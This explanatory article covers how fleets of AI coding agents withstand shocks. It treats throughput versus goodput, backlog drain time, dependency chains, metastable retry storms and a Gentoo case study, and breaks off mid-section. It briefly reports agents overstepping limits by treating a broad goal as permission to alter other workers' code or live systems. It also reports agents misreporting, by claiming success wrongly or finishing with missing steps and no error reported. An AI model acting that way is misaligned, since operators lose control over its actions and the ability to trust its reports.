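# How multi-agent AI systems withstand shocks when they are run for throughput

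## What does it mean for a system of AI agents to withstand a shock?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a file editor, a web search or a command line. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and repeats. Agents that run at the same time and share tools, queues, permissions or data form a multi-agent deployment. Sharing saves money and lets the agents build on one another's work, but it also means one failure can reach all of them.

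Suppose a software company runs forty coding agents. Staff put jobs such as fixing a bug or updating a library into a queue. An agent takes a job, reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and submits the change to the repository, which holds the company's official copy of the code. All forty agents send requests to the language model's provider through one software interface, called an API. They also share one set of credentials, the keys that determine what the holder may do in other systems.

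Fleets like this exist. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes 16 agents at the AI company Anthropic that wrote a 100,000-line compiler in one codebase over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) reports that hundreds of agents at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, pushed changes to the same project for about a week.

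### Four shared things, and how each can fail

The model API limits how many requests and how much text it accepts per minute. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) report starting 11 coding agents on a single API key on April 15, 2026. Three failed, two because their connections dropped and one because of a server error. Each of the three had already used about 45,000 tokens, the word fragments that providers use to measure text. The API could have served all 11 agents one after another, and *HiveMind* argues that starting them five seconds apart would have prevented every failure.

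Agents working in the same repository can undo or contradict each other's changes. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes an obvious case, in which two agents edit the same file, and a worse one, in which one agent renames a field in an interface while another writes code that uses the old name. The rename and the new code can merge without a conflict and still be incompatible.

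When agents share a credential, they all stop at once if it expires or the provider blocks it. If the credential allows too much, one agent's mistake can also do damage well outside its own job. *Loop Engineering* (2026) lists failures from long-running software work, such as agents treating a broad goal as permission to change another worker's code or touch live systems.

The job queue has to record which agent is doing which job, and keeping that record can itself hold up the work. Lin's first design let agents claim tasks in a shared file, with a lock so that only one could write at a time. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, and Lin saw some fail while still holding the lock. A queue can also hand out the same job twice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a case in which an agent submits its change but fails before the submission is recorded.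 The scheduler still lists the job as unfinished, so a second agent submits the change again.

### Three kinds of shock

A shock is a sudden failure, surge of load or attack that takes a system out of its normal state. For the coding fleet, it helps to sort shocks by how they affect the work.

Some shocks reduce capacity. For example, the provider might halve the request limit, a machine might go down, or an API key might expire. Jobs keep arriving at the same rate, but the agents can complete fewer of them.

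Other shocks add load. A security alert may put 500 urgent jobs into the queue in ten minutes. An attacker could send the same flood, which the operator would want to handle differently. *From Reactive to Agentic Resilience* (Chatzimiltis, Boloursaz Mashhadi and colleagues, 2026) models this problem for mobile networks, where thousands of phones may try to connect at once after an outage or because a botnet directs them to. The network should serve legitimate users and filter out the attack, but any real filter also turns away some legitimate users. Phones in the model also retry when a request times out, so an overload produces more requests. Engineers call this a retry storm, and it can continue after the original cause is gone.

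The third kind of shock is corrupted content. A false statement gets into a design document that all forty agents read, either because an agent made a mistake or because somebody planted it. This kind of shock is the hardest to see because no machine slows down and no request fails. The agents keep working at full speed and build on the false statement, which is how an error cascade begins.

An event can be more than one kind of shock. A slow API reduces capacity, and it also causes a surge when agents retry their timed-out requests.

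### Throughput and goodput

Throughput is the amount of work a system processes per unit of time. Goodput is the part of throughput that ends as correct, finished work. A shock of corrupted content may sharply reduce goodput without changing throughput, so an operator who watches only throughput will miss it.

Throughput and goodput can differ widely even without a shock. Cursor's fleet reached a peak throughput of about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour, but nobody published its goodput. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the team stopped requiring every commit to be correct because, under that rule, a single small error halted the whole fleet. The team accepted a small, steady error rate instead. Fortune (2026) judged the project buggy, incomplete and not ready for production.

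A system can finish faster because its agents are failing. When Agyemang and colleagues ran simulated agents against a mock API, uncoordinated groups of ten or more finished sooner than coordinated ones because 72 to 100% of their agents had died.

Measuring goodput requires something other than the agent to judge the result, because agents sometimes claim success wrongly. Jarmak therefore treats such a claim only as a signal that there is something to check. *AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave five agent systems a stream of tasks on one small shared machine and used separate programs to check the final files. When twenty tasks arrived over an hour, every system's success rate was 13 to 23 percentage points lower than when it did the same tasks one at a time.

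Verified work per hour, or goodput, does not measure how much of the work a system finishes. On the lighter ten-task workloads, GPT-5.6-sol delivered 5.74 tasks' worth of verified work an hour, compared with 4.09 for Claude Opus 5. But GPT-5.6-sol stopped earlier and completed 71% of the work, while Claude Opus 5 completed 80%. A goodput figure should therefore come with the share of jobs that were finished.

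### Robustness and recovery

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) adopts a common definition of resilience, the ability to "withstand, adapt to, and recover from disruptive events". This covers at least two properties, robustness (how little performance falls) and recovery (how fast it returns), and a system can have one without the other. A fleet that loses 10% of its goodput for a day is more robust than one that loses 90% for five minutes, but it loses 2.4 hours' worth of normal work, while the other loses less than five minutes' worth.

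Researchers who work on agents use "resilience" to mean different things. *ResMAS* (2026) defines it as the area under the curve of accuracy plotted against the rate of injected errors. This measure does not include time, so it captures only robustness. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) measures both how far a group's welfare drops and how quickly it recovers. Two results about "resilience" may therefore not be comparable.

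A claim of resilience also has to name the shock, because a fleet may keep working after a machine dies but fail when a shared file contains a false sentence. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) similarly argues that reliability claims mean little unless they define failure and state the operating conditions.

### The curve and its measures

The usual way to see both properties at once is to plot performance over time. The idea goes back to work by Bruneau and colleagues in 2003 on what *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) calls the resilience triangle. Performance drops and then recovers, and the area of the dip is the loss. Many authors call the plot a resilience curve. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) prefers "performance curve", a sensible choice since the plot shows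 performance.

Here is such a curve for the coding fleet, with invented numbers. The line is normally flat at 60 accepted changes an hour. At 10:00 the provider cuts the request limit, and the line drops to 12. At 10:30 the provider restores the limit, which ends the shock, but the line rises only to 30 because many agents have crashed and must restart their jobs. At 11:00 it reaches 60. At 11:10 it falls to 40 because a batch of changes written against out-of-date code fails its tests. At 11:40 it returns to 60 and stays there.

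Four measures describe this morning.

- Depth of the fall: from 60 to 12 an hour, or 80%.
- Recovery time: 70 minutes, from the end of the shock at 10:30 until 11:40, when goodput is back to normal and stays there.
- Work lost: 49 changes, the area between the flat line and the actual one. The half-hour of the shock accounts for 24 of them, the next half-hour for 15 and the later sag for 10.
- Extra work spent on recovering: 2.7 million tokens. Between 10:30 and 11:40 the fleet delivers 45 changes, which at a usual 100,000 tokens each should take 4.5 million. Suppose it uses 7.2 million.

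More than half of the lost work occurs after the shock ends. The 49 changes are still in the queue, and a busier fleet takes longer to clear them.

Without the words "and stays there", the recovery time would be 30 minutes, since the line touches 60 at 11:00. Engineers therefore add a hold period. Chatzimiltis and colleagues count a network as recovered once its performance score has returned to 95% of the target and stayed there for 30 seconds. Coding agents need a longer hold, perhaps half an hour in this example, because their jobs can take much longer than a phone's connection.

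Studies also measure recovery time from different starting points. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, describes recovery time as running from the lowest point of the curve. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) includes the time it takes to notice that a group of agents has drifted off course. Measuring from the end of the shock separates what the fleet does afterwards from the length of the outage, which the fleet's operator often cannot control. This works less well for corrupted content, because copies of a false document's claims may remain in other files after someone deletes the document.

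The extra work a system does to recover from a shock is the measure people most often leave out. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) compared agents doing household tasks in a simulator. Two methods succeeded almost equally often, 56.3% and 55.8% of the time, but one put 4.8 times as much effort into recovering from disturbances. In a fleet, that effort uses up part of an API limit that other agents need.

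### Why agents are unlike ordinary software clients

When a phone app fetches the weather, it sends a request that takes a fraction of a second and contains everything the server needs. If the request fails, a few lines of code determine whether to send it again, and an engineer can read those lines beforehand.

Agents can run for a long time, and each tool call is another chance to fail. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 coding sessions from 43 developers. The median session made 25 tool calls, the average was 101, and the top 1% made at least 1,438. If each call independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the session, a 25-call session would survive 98% of the time and a 1,438-call session only 24%.

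Agents also carry context that a crash can destroy. At the median step in the same sessions, the model drew on about 119,000 tokens of earlier conversation, file contents and test results. Agyemang and colleagues note that an agent typically cannot resume after a call fails mid-session, and it loses what it had learned. Even if the context was saved, a restarted agent may have to send all of it through the model again. For forty agents with contexts of that median size, this comes to nearly five million tokens before any of them produces new output, so restarting many agents at once creates its own surge in load.

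Finally, after a failure, the agent chooses whether to wait, repeat the request, look for another tool or give up. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) reports that reasoning around a single failed tool takes three to five model calls and 1 to 2.5 seconds. Another design in the same comparison did not recover from some combined failures and ran to the end with steps missing and no error reported.

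Agents tend to use more tokens when they fail. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) found that, on a single software task, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run used 81,510. One reason, according to *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), is that error messages and failed patches accumulate in the context, and the model processes them again at every turn. However, one model in that study had larger contexts when it succeeded. Where the pattern holds, a shock that makes agents fail also increases the load on the API they share.

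### Two ways to optimise for throughput

People who say they run a fleet of agents for maximum throughput may mean that they raise its capacity, the most work it could do in an hour, or that they use all the capacity it already has.

The difference shows in utilisation (ρ), which is arriving load divided by capacity, and in headroom, which is the capacity left unused in normal running. Suppose the invented fleet receives 60 jobs an hour and can handle 75. Its utilisation is 0.8 and its headroom is 15 jobs an hour. Management now wants 72 jobs an hour. If it sends them to the existing fleet, utilisation rises to 0.96 and headroom falls to 3. If it first raises capacity to 90, utilisation stays at 0.8 and headroom rises to 18. Throughput is the same either way, but raising capacity first leaves six times as much headroom for recovering from the next API failure.

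A system can gain capacity without adding machines. Cursor's agents spent much of their time waiting for code to compile, and Lin saw throughput rise several-fold after the project was split into self-contained parts. The team also removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were queueing behind it. This raised capacity too, which can help a fleet handle a surge of work, but it took away a check that might have caught bad content such as a false document.

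Utilisation also has to be measured for a specific resource. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the machine's processors were typically less than 30% busy while tasks sat waiting. An operator who saw only the processors would conclude that the fleet had plenty of spare capacity and send it more work, even if the API limit had been reached or the job queue was full.

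## Why does a busier system take longer to recover?

The invented coding fleet ended its bad morning with 49 changes still in the queue. It can clear them only with its headroom, the capacity left over after handling new jobs. With capacity for 75 jobs an hour and 60 arriving, it has headroom of 15 an hour and clears the backlog in a little over three hours. If management has raised the load to 72 jobs an hour, the headroom is only 3 an hour and the same backlog takes more than sixteen hours to clear.

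### The drain time

Suppose a system can handle μ tasks a minute and λ tasks arrive, so that ρ = λ/μ. It stops completely for T minutes while tasks keep arriving, which leaves a backlog of λT. After the restart it works at its full rate μ, but new arrivals use up λ of that, and only μ − λ remains for the backlog. Therefore

drain time = λT / (μ − λ) = Tρ / (1 − ρ).

Suppose a system that can handle 100 tasks a minute stops for ten minutes. At 50% load, 500 tasks pile up. Once the system restarts, new tasks take up half its capacity, so it clears the backlog at 50 tasks a minute and needs 10 minutes to recover. At 80% load, it has 800 tasks to clear at 20 a minute, which takes 40 minutes. At 95%, it has 950 to clear at 5 a minute, which takes 190 minutes. The backlog at 95% load is less than twice the backlog at 50%, but the spare capacity is a tenth as large. Adding one percentage point of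 load lengthens the recovery by about 24 seconds at 50% load and by 50 minutes at 95%.

A system that normally runs at 100% of its capacity can't clear a backlog while work keeps arriving at the same rate, because it has no spare capacity. InfoQ's *The Mathematics of Backlogs* gives an example in which 25 programs each process 400 messages a second and 10,000 messages arrive every second. A faulty update disables 15 of the programs for ten minutes, and 3.6 million messages accumulate. All 25 programs then return to normal, but the backlog doesn't shrink. Five more programs would clear it in half an hour. Amazon's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* describes the case of a system that normally runs at 50%. After an hour's outage, it needs double the capacity it normally uses for another hour to catch up.

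The formula also gives the longest stop a system can recover from in a given time. For the backlog to clear within 30 minutes, the stop can last at most 30 minutes at 50% load, 7.5 minutes at 80% and about a minute and a half at 95%.

Measured by finished tasks, the system at 95% load recovers as soon as it restarts, because it finishes 100 tasks a minute while it drains the backlog, more than its usual 95. But a task that arrives just after the restart has 950 others ahead of it and waits nine and a half minutes. Drain time is the same as recovery time only if late results don't count as normal goodput. Excluding them is reasonable for urgent security fixes, but not for library updates that nobody needs before morning.

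### Why uneven tasks make the queue longer

Queues form without any shock, because tasks arrive irregularly and differ in length. For one worker who takes tasks in order of arrival, with arrivals at random moments, a textbook result called the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average wait before a task starts:

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × S × (1 + C²) / 2.

Here S is the average task length and C² measures how much lengths vary (the variance divided by the square of the average). The first factor also appears in the drain time. C² is zero when all tasks are equally long. It grows when a few tasks are very long, and this adds to waiting because tasks that arrive during a long one have to wait for it to end.

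Agents' tasks vary a lot in length. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) tested agents on scientific workflows. One team of agents had a median run of 54.9 minutes and a mean of 112.8, and a tenth of its runs took longer than 272.2 minutes. A lognormal distribution, a common model for long-tailed durations, has a C² of about 3.2 with this median and mean. It puts the slowest tenth of runs above 256 minutes, close to the measured figure. The table uses this estimate of C².

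| Utilisation | Time to clear a ten-minute stop | Average wait, equal tasks | Average wait, tasks as uneven as the agent team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | 0.5 task lengths | 2.1 task lengths |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 2 task lengths | 8.4 task lengths |
| 90% | 90 minutes | 4.5 task lengths | 19 task lengths |
| 95% | 190 minutes | 9.5 task lengths | 40 task lengths |

Forty agents sharing one queue would have shorter waits than these, because a long task would block only one of the forty. Waits would still climb steeply as utilisation approached 100%.

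An operator who picks a model by its typical speed can end up with a longer queue. In the same tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had a median run of 7.8 minutes, against 14.0 for GPT-5.6 Terra at its maximum setting. Their means were almost equal (22.8 and 21.8 minutes) because Sol had more very long runs. At the same load, Sol would probably produce the longer queue, even though it is usually faster.

Demand on a shared model API is just as uneven. Across 60 agent tasks, *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) measured between 52,000 and 8.4 million tokens per task. Agents may also share the API with people who are only chatting, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agentic coding tasks use, on average, 1,200 times as many tokens as code chat.

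Running short tasks first would help if we could tell in advance which ones were short. But *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) found that token use varied widely across ten runs of the same prompt on the same codebase. Some runs are long even though the task is not. In one case in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*, the agent took many turns because it kept failing and retrying.

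*Q-GARS* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) describes how a few long tasks can delay everything behind them even when total capacity is sufficient. Zhang and Emu simulated small software services rather than agents. Their scheduler keeps revising the order of tasks. Compared with a rule that favours the task with the least work left, it cut average completion time by 2.1% overall and by up to 16.8% when delays had a long tail.

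The average time to clear a backlog depends only on the amount of work waiting and the spare capacity, so uneven task lengths don't change it. They do make any single recovery harder to predict, especially at high load.

### Adding capacity and filling it

Suppose the operator raises capacity from 100 to 125 tasks a minute and leaves the load at 95. A ten-minute stop still creates a backlog of 950 tasks, but the system now has spare capacity of 30 tasks a minute instead of 5, so it clears the backlog in about 32 minutes instead of 190.

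If the operator then fills the new capacity to 95%, about 119 tasks arrive each minute and the headroom is a little over 6 tasks per minute. The drain time is 190 minutes again. It depends only on T and ρ, so a larger system recovers no faster than a small one at the same utilisation. The operator does get 25% more finished work, which is the obvious reason to fill the new capacity.

Headroom also costs money every day but helps only after a failure. InfoQ calculates that a system that needs 25 programs in normal running would need 32, or 28% more, to clear a worst-case backlog of five million messages within half an hour. Removing the extra seven saves money at once, and nothing looks worse until the next outage.

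Pay can have the same effect. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, reports that managers in interviews considered it rational to trade resilience for performance because their pay rewarded performance. One of his examples is Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, which cut safety margins and fallback structures before a planned stock-market listing. Performance rose at first, but the system later broke down. Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, adds that crises are still very rare when margins are only just sufficient, so firms are tempted to trim them further.

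None of this evidence comes from agent fleets, but the same incentives apply to them. A software company seldom runs out of bugs to fix, so it nearly always has more work to fill the spare capacity.

### When tasks wait for other tasks

Agents often work in chains, where one writes a module, another tests it and a third merges it with modules from elsewhere. A delay in one task can therefore also hold up tasks that were never in its queue.

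Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues (2023), in *Timeliness criticality in complex systems*, model this with train timetables and production networks in mind. Each task has some slack in its schedule, the buffer B, which absorbs delay. The delay of task i at step t is

τᵢ(t) = max(0, maxⱼ τⱼ(t−1) − B) + εᵢ(t).

The inner maximum is over the K earlier tasks whose output task i needs, because task i can start only when its last input arrives. The buffer reduces the largest of these K delays by B, but not below zero, and then a new random delay ε is added.

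To solve the equation, Moran and colleagues assume a very large network in which every task has the same buffer and needs exactly K inputs, drawn at random at each step. Delays affect only the next step. The fresh delays are independent and exponentially distributed, so very long ones are rare.

There is then a critical buffer B꜀. Above it, delays die out. Below it, they accumulate, and the average delay grows by B꜀ − B at every step without limit. Measured in units of the average fresh delay, the critical value satisfies

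B꜀ × exp(1 − B꜀) = 1/K.

For K = 1, the slack B must be more than 1 times the average delay to stop delays from accumulating. The model then has the same equation as a single queue in which a task arrives every B minutes, and B > 1 means that utilisation is below 100%. For K = 5, the threshold rises to 3.99. If each stage of a software pipeline needs the work of five agents and fresh delays average 10 minutes, every stage needs about 40 minutes of slack. With only 30 minutes, which is still three times the average delay, the project falls about another 10 minutes behind at each stage.

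Recovery also slows as the buffer approaches its critical value. In simulations with K = 5, halving the distance between the two made disturbances in the average delay last about three times as long. An operator who gradually reduces the buffer would therefore see slower recoveries and occasional very large delays before the schedule fails altogether.

The exact numbers are not a sound basis for planning. A simulated network of 10,000 tasks had a critical buffer of about 3.67 rather than 3.99. Moran and colleagues also expect the transition to change if the random delays have a heavy tail, and agents' delays may have one, judging by their run times. The team found a critical buffer in less regular networks too, using recorded contacts between pupils at a high school and between employees at a workplace, but the delays were still simulated. Bouchaud, who worked on the model, calls it and its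 relatives toy models and says there is no "smoking gun" for them in economic data.

Real systems can also change who depends on whom. *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (Martin, Moran and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar model in which stocks of goods take the place of slack time. Below a critical level of stock, the failure of a few firms can spread until the whole economy collapses. This fragile state disappears when firms have enough alternative suppliers and can switch to them fast enough.

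### A productive project that depended on one person

Gentoo is a free operating system that volunteers maintain. *The Rise and Fall of a Central Contributor* (Zanetti, Scholtes and colleagues, 2013) analysed ten years of its bug tracker, including 140,216 bug reports and about 150,000 times when one contributor passed a bug to another or involved someone else.

From October 2004, a volunteer whom Zanetti and colleagues call Alice gradually took over the sorting of incoming reports. While she was active, the median times to answer and to resolve a report were less than a tenth of what they were before and afterwards. Other people also stopped working with each other directly, and a measure of how far the network of contributors centred on one person rose from about 0.3 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed Alice from the data, the share of the remaining contributors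 who belonged to the main connected group fell from about 75% to 30% over two years.

In early 2007, the project suspended Alice for a couple of weeks after a dispute, and response times jumped. Despite this warning, nobody reorganised the work. She left suddenly in March 2008, and from then on new bug reports came in faster than the community resolved them. Volunteers set up a team with formal procedures to replace her, but response times did not return to their earlier level.

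Schweitzer, a co-author of the earlier study, now says the project had high productivity and low resilience before the breakdown. He also reports that, before Alice left, it had begun to recover more slowly from disturbances, and that it later settled at an acceptable level of performance below its peak.

The "low resilience" is partly a result of how resilience is defined. *Struggling with change* (2022), which supplies the measures, computes robustness as one minus the network's centralisation, so a project that relies on one person scores badly even if nothing goes wrong. The slow response times after 2008 are better evidence because they show what happened when she left.

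Gentoo is still a single case, and Zanetti and colleagues say that they cannot establish causation. A broader comparison, *The dynamics of leadership and success in software development teams* (2024), found that software projects gained popularity faster after their lead developer changed, and that the most successful projects were hardly affected. Popularity doesn't measure how quickly a project fixes bugs, but the result makes it hard to assume that Gentoo is typical.

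As in the Gentoo case, the operator of a multi-agent system can see every performance figure improve while the system comes to depend on one component. An agent that plans or merges everyone's work could be in Alice's position. It would be easier to replace than she was, since the operator can start another copy of the same model, provided that the agent's records have survived. However, the Gentoo data does not show that high utilisation slows recovery, because Alice recalled working about four hours a day and nothing suggests that she had reached her limit.

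### What the simple model leaves out

The drain-time formula assumes that tasks arrive at a constant rate, that the system keeps every task and treats them all alike, and that its capacity is fixed. Any of these assumptions can be false, and in some cases that helps the operator.

Putting urgent tasks first shortens their delay but not the total recovery time. Suppose 20 of the 95 tasks arriving each minute can be postponed. If the system sets them aside after the ten-minute stop, it has 750 urgent tasks to clear with a headroom of 25 a minute, so urgent work is back to normal after 30 minutes instead of 190. The postponed tasks take another 160 minutes, so full recovery still takes 190. This is the cheapest way to run a system nearly full, but it works only if a good part of the load can wait. Amazon similarly reports that customers prefer fresh data to be processed before the old backlog.

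Shedding load, or discarding tasks, shortens the total recovery time. If the system restarts by dropping every task that has waited more than five minutes, the backlog halves and the drain time falls to 95 minutes. This makes sense when nobody wants the old results any more, but not for tasks like bug fixes, which are still needed however long they have waited.

Elastic capacity can help even more. If the operator doubles capacity to 200 at the restart, the backlog of 950 clears in about 9 minutes, or 14 if the new machines take five minutes to start. But extra machines help only if they add capacity where it is short. Adding agents won't speed up a fleet that has reached its API limit, and InfoQ describes a team that tripled its own service before finding that the bottleneck was further down the pipeline.

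The formula also omits other factors that slow recovery. Load varies over the day, so a backlog that forms just before the busiest hours may grow before it shrinks. Old tasks can also take longer to process, for instance because stored data has expired. InfoQ allows for this by reducing the surplus by, for example, 30%, which turns a 30-minute recovery into 43 minutes. At high load, that reduction may be far too small. If stale tasks slow all of the work by just 5%, a system with a capacity of 100 requests a minute and a load of 95 has no surplus left. Five retried requests a minute would also use up the surplus.

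## Why can an overload continue after its cause has gone?

Some systems never clear their backlog, even with headroom, because a long queue creates more work. The drain-time formula, which predicts that any headroom is enough, leaves out this extra work. If clients repeat every request that takes too long, the backlog can keep the load above capacity after the original problem has gone. Engineers call this self-sustaining overload a metastable failure. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) for a pattern that operators already knew as retry storms, death spirals or persistent congestion.

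### A database that never catches up

One of their examples is a database that can handle 300 queries a second, with clients that repeat a query once if they get no answer within a second. Suppose 280 queries arrive each second and the network fails for ten seconds. Without retries, 2,800 queries would pile up, and the database would clear them in 140 seconds using its spare capacity of 20 queries a second.

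With retries, 560 queries arrive each second, because every query waits in the queue for more than a second and every client sends its query again. The database still answers 300 a second, so the queue grows by 260 a second. By the time the answers arrive, the clients have stopped waiting for them. Brooker's *Metastability and Distributed Systems* describes such a system as "Up, but down." Throughput is at its maximum and goodput is close to zero, although the network is working again and nothing is left to repair.

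The operator can end the overload by cutting arrivals to below 150 a second. Even if clients send every query twice, the load then stays below 300 a second and the queue shrinks. Once answers arrive within a second, the retries stop and the operator can restore the full load.

Below 150 queries a second, the system is stable, meaning it recovers from any temporary overload once the trigger has gone. Between 150 and 300, it works well but is vulnerable. A trigger that overloads it for long enough can push it into the failed state, and a sustaining effect (here, the retries) then keeps it there. Bronson and colleagues consider the sustaining effect the root cause, because many different triggers can lead to the same collapse.

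Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a general rule for the limit:

stable limit = normal capacity / (w₁ × w₂).

Here w₁ is the largest factor by which the sustaining effect can multiply the load, and w₂ is the largest factor by which it can slow the system down. With two attempts per query and no slowdown, the limit is 300/2 = 150. With four attempts the limit is 75, and with unlimited retries no load is safe.

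In a case at Twitter, a service slowed down because it spent more time clearing its memory as its queue grew. That left less time for requests, which made the queue longer. Engineers brought the load back to its earlier level, but the service did not recover until they restarted it.

Above the stable limit, small differences in the trigger can decide whether a system recovers. Huang and colleagues ran MongoDB, a widely used database, at about 6,200 requests a second, with a client that waited three seconds and then retried up to four times. When they cut the main server's processor capacity by 78% for ten seconds, the database recovered. After an 80% cut of the same length, it was still failing when the run ended several minutes later. Attempts had risen to about 20,000 a second, and goodput had fallen by 90%. The database did recover when the 80% cut lasted nine seconds instead of ten, and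 when the load was 4,200 requests a second. An operator whose system has survived one incident therefore can't assume that it will survive a slightly longer one.

### Why operators accept the risk

Bronson and colleagues argue that operators choose the vulnerable state because it is more efficient. To stay stable, the database in the example would have to leave half its capacity unused, or three-quarters if clients made four attempts at each request. A cache, which keeps recent answers in memory, gives operators more reason to accept the risk. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second, behind a cache that answers 90% of all requests. Together they can serve 3,000 a second, but if the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 go to the database, which then answers too late for the cache to refill.

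Retries also lower the everyday error rate. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* calculates that a single retry raises a service's availability from 99% to 99.99%. This assumes the two attempts fail independently, which may be true of random network errors but isn't true of an overload. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, warns that a team watching only its daily error rate may conclude more retries are always better. The same retries can turn a small outage into a retry storm.

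USENIX's *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, a conference talk summary, argues that avoiding the vulnerable state is sometimes impossible and otherwise requires a lot of expensive spare capacity. That is a good argument if the failures are rare or short. The best evidence of the harm they do is the survey by Huang and colleagues, who searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that appeared to be metastable, or 22 at 11 organisations with the Twitter case included. Retries sustained more than half of them. The most common duration was four to ten hours, and an outage at IBM lasted three days. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable failures.

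The survey can't show how often such failures happen, because companies mostly publish reports on severe outages and the survey doesn't count vulnerable systems that ran for years without trouble. Some reports also lacked detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement. One case supports keeping more headroom. A database cluster at the company Ably normally ran at 10 to 30% of its capacity, and it recovered by itself after a large surge with many retries.

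Engineers can also make the next failure worse by misreading the last one. After a retry storm at Spotify, engineers added detailed logging of failed requests to find out what had happened. In the next overload, writing those logs added work to every retry.

### When a retry storm can start

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) calculates in advance which settings put a system at risk. Its model tracks the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting for a retry. In the main example, a server handles 10 requests a second and 9.5 arrive. Clients wait nine seconds and retry up to three times. The queue was still full ten minutes after the end of a simulated 200-second surge to 20 requests a second.

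The danger depends on how long the queue takes to clear compared with the timeout. This server needs nine seconds to handle 90 requests, so most requests that join a longer queue will time out. Some requests time out in shorter queues because service times vary, and the expected recovery time starts to rise sharply at a queue length of about 75.

With room for 100 requests in the queue, the trap exists when between 9 and 10.5 requests arrive each second. At lower rates even a full queue empties fairly quickly, and at higher rates the server is overloaded and the queue fills without any trigger. Cutting arrivals from 9.5 to 8 a second ended the storm. The worst-case rule would have required a cut to 2.5, because each request can lead to four attempts. The smaller cut probably worked because this queue rejects further requests when it is full, so it never holds more than about ten seconds of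 work.

Low utilisation does not protect a system if clients retry often enough. In another example, 0.5 requests a second pass through a first server to a second one that can handle 2.8, so the second server runs at 18% utilisation. But clients wait only five seconds and may retry five times. If every request is attempted six times, the load rises to 3 requests a second, which is more than the second server can handle. Alvaro and colleagues estimate that this system needs about ten million seconds, or nearly four months, to settle.

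In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) object that the older account describes symptoms, such as overload and low goodput, instead of causes. They look for a "metastable fault", a cycle in which each component disturbs another by trying to stabilise itself. In a retry storm, the client tries to clear its list of unanswered requests by resending them, which lengthens the server's queue. The server tries to clear that queue in order, so it spends time on repeats of requests it has already answered while new requests wait and time out.

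A system can contain such a cycle for years without failing, because it fails only if the scheduling (the order in which components do their work) keeps favouring the disturbing actions. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that every metastable failure in their model requires such a cycle, so designers can look for cycles before a failure occurs.

This also suggests a different remedy, in which the server puts first attempts in a separate queue and serves them before retries instead of discarding load. That could work if the server can tell the two apart. The new account also covers failures that aren't overloads, such as an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept swinging up and down. It disagrees with the older work less than it seems to, since Bronson and colleagues already blamed the feedback loop. It mainly adds that the order of service is part of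 the cause.

### How retries multiply in a fleet of agents

A request from an agent often passes through several layers of software, each with its own retry rule. tianpan.co (2026), an engineer's blog, names three such layers: the provider's software library, the gateway that forwards a company's requests, and the agent's own loop. If each layer makes up to three attempts, one step by the agent can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. Five layers could produce 243. These maximums occur only if every attempt fails, as happens in a complete outage. With 27 attempts, the stable limit is below 4% of capacity.

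The blog recommends at most two or three retries in total across all layers. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) likewise suggests that lower layers retry once or not at all and leave further retries to the layers above. Retries can also harm the agent that sends them, even if they overload nothing else. If an agent reaches its request limit and its retries count against that limit, it can use up the rest of its allowance without finishing anything.

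Limiting the attempts per request doesn't prevent the repeated work that follows when an agent dies. If a replacement has to start from the beginning, an agent that dies at its second call wastes one successful call, while an agent that dies at its 24th wastes 23. Suppose a job takes n calls and each call has a probability p of killing the agent, after any retries. The average number of calls per finished job is then

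((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p.

For a job of 25 calls, the median coding session in *TraceLab*, this gives 29 calls if 1% of calls fail, 52 if 5% fail and 129 if 10% fail. A fleet that normally uses half of its API capacity would therefore become overloaded if about 5% of calls failed, and the overload could make more calls fail. Longer jobs reach this point at a lower failure rate. A job of 101 calls, the average in *TraceLab*, needs 176 calls if 1% fail.

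The formula assumes that calls fail independently and use the same amount of compute. Agents' later calls usually carry more context, so counting calls may understate the compute used by repeated work. Saving an agent's progress after each step would avoid most of this repetition.

### What abandoned requests leave behind

In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested cancelling work when nobody is waiting for the answer any more. They used vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on one graphics processor, with a model that could answer about 2.8 calls a second. The prompts averaged 12,000 tokens, and the calls imitated those of agents and other clients with a fixed time budget. If a client had no complete answer after two minutes, it retried up to three times, with a random pause of up to three seconds before each retry.

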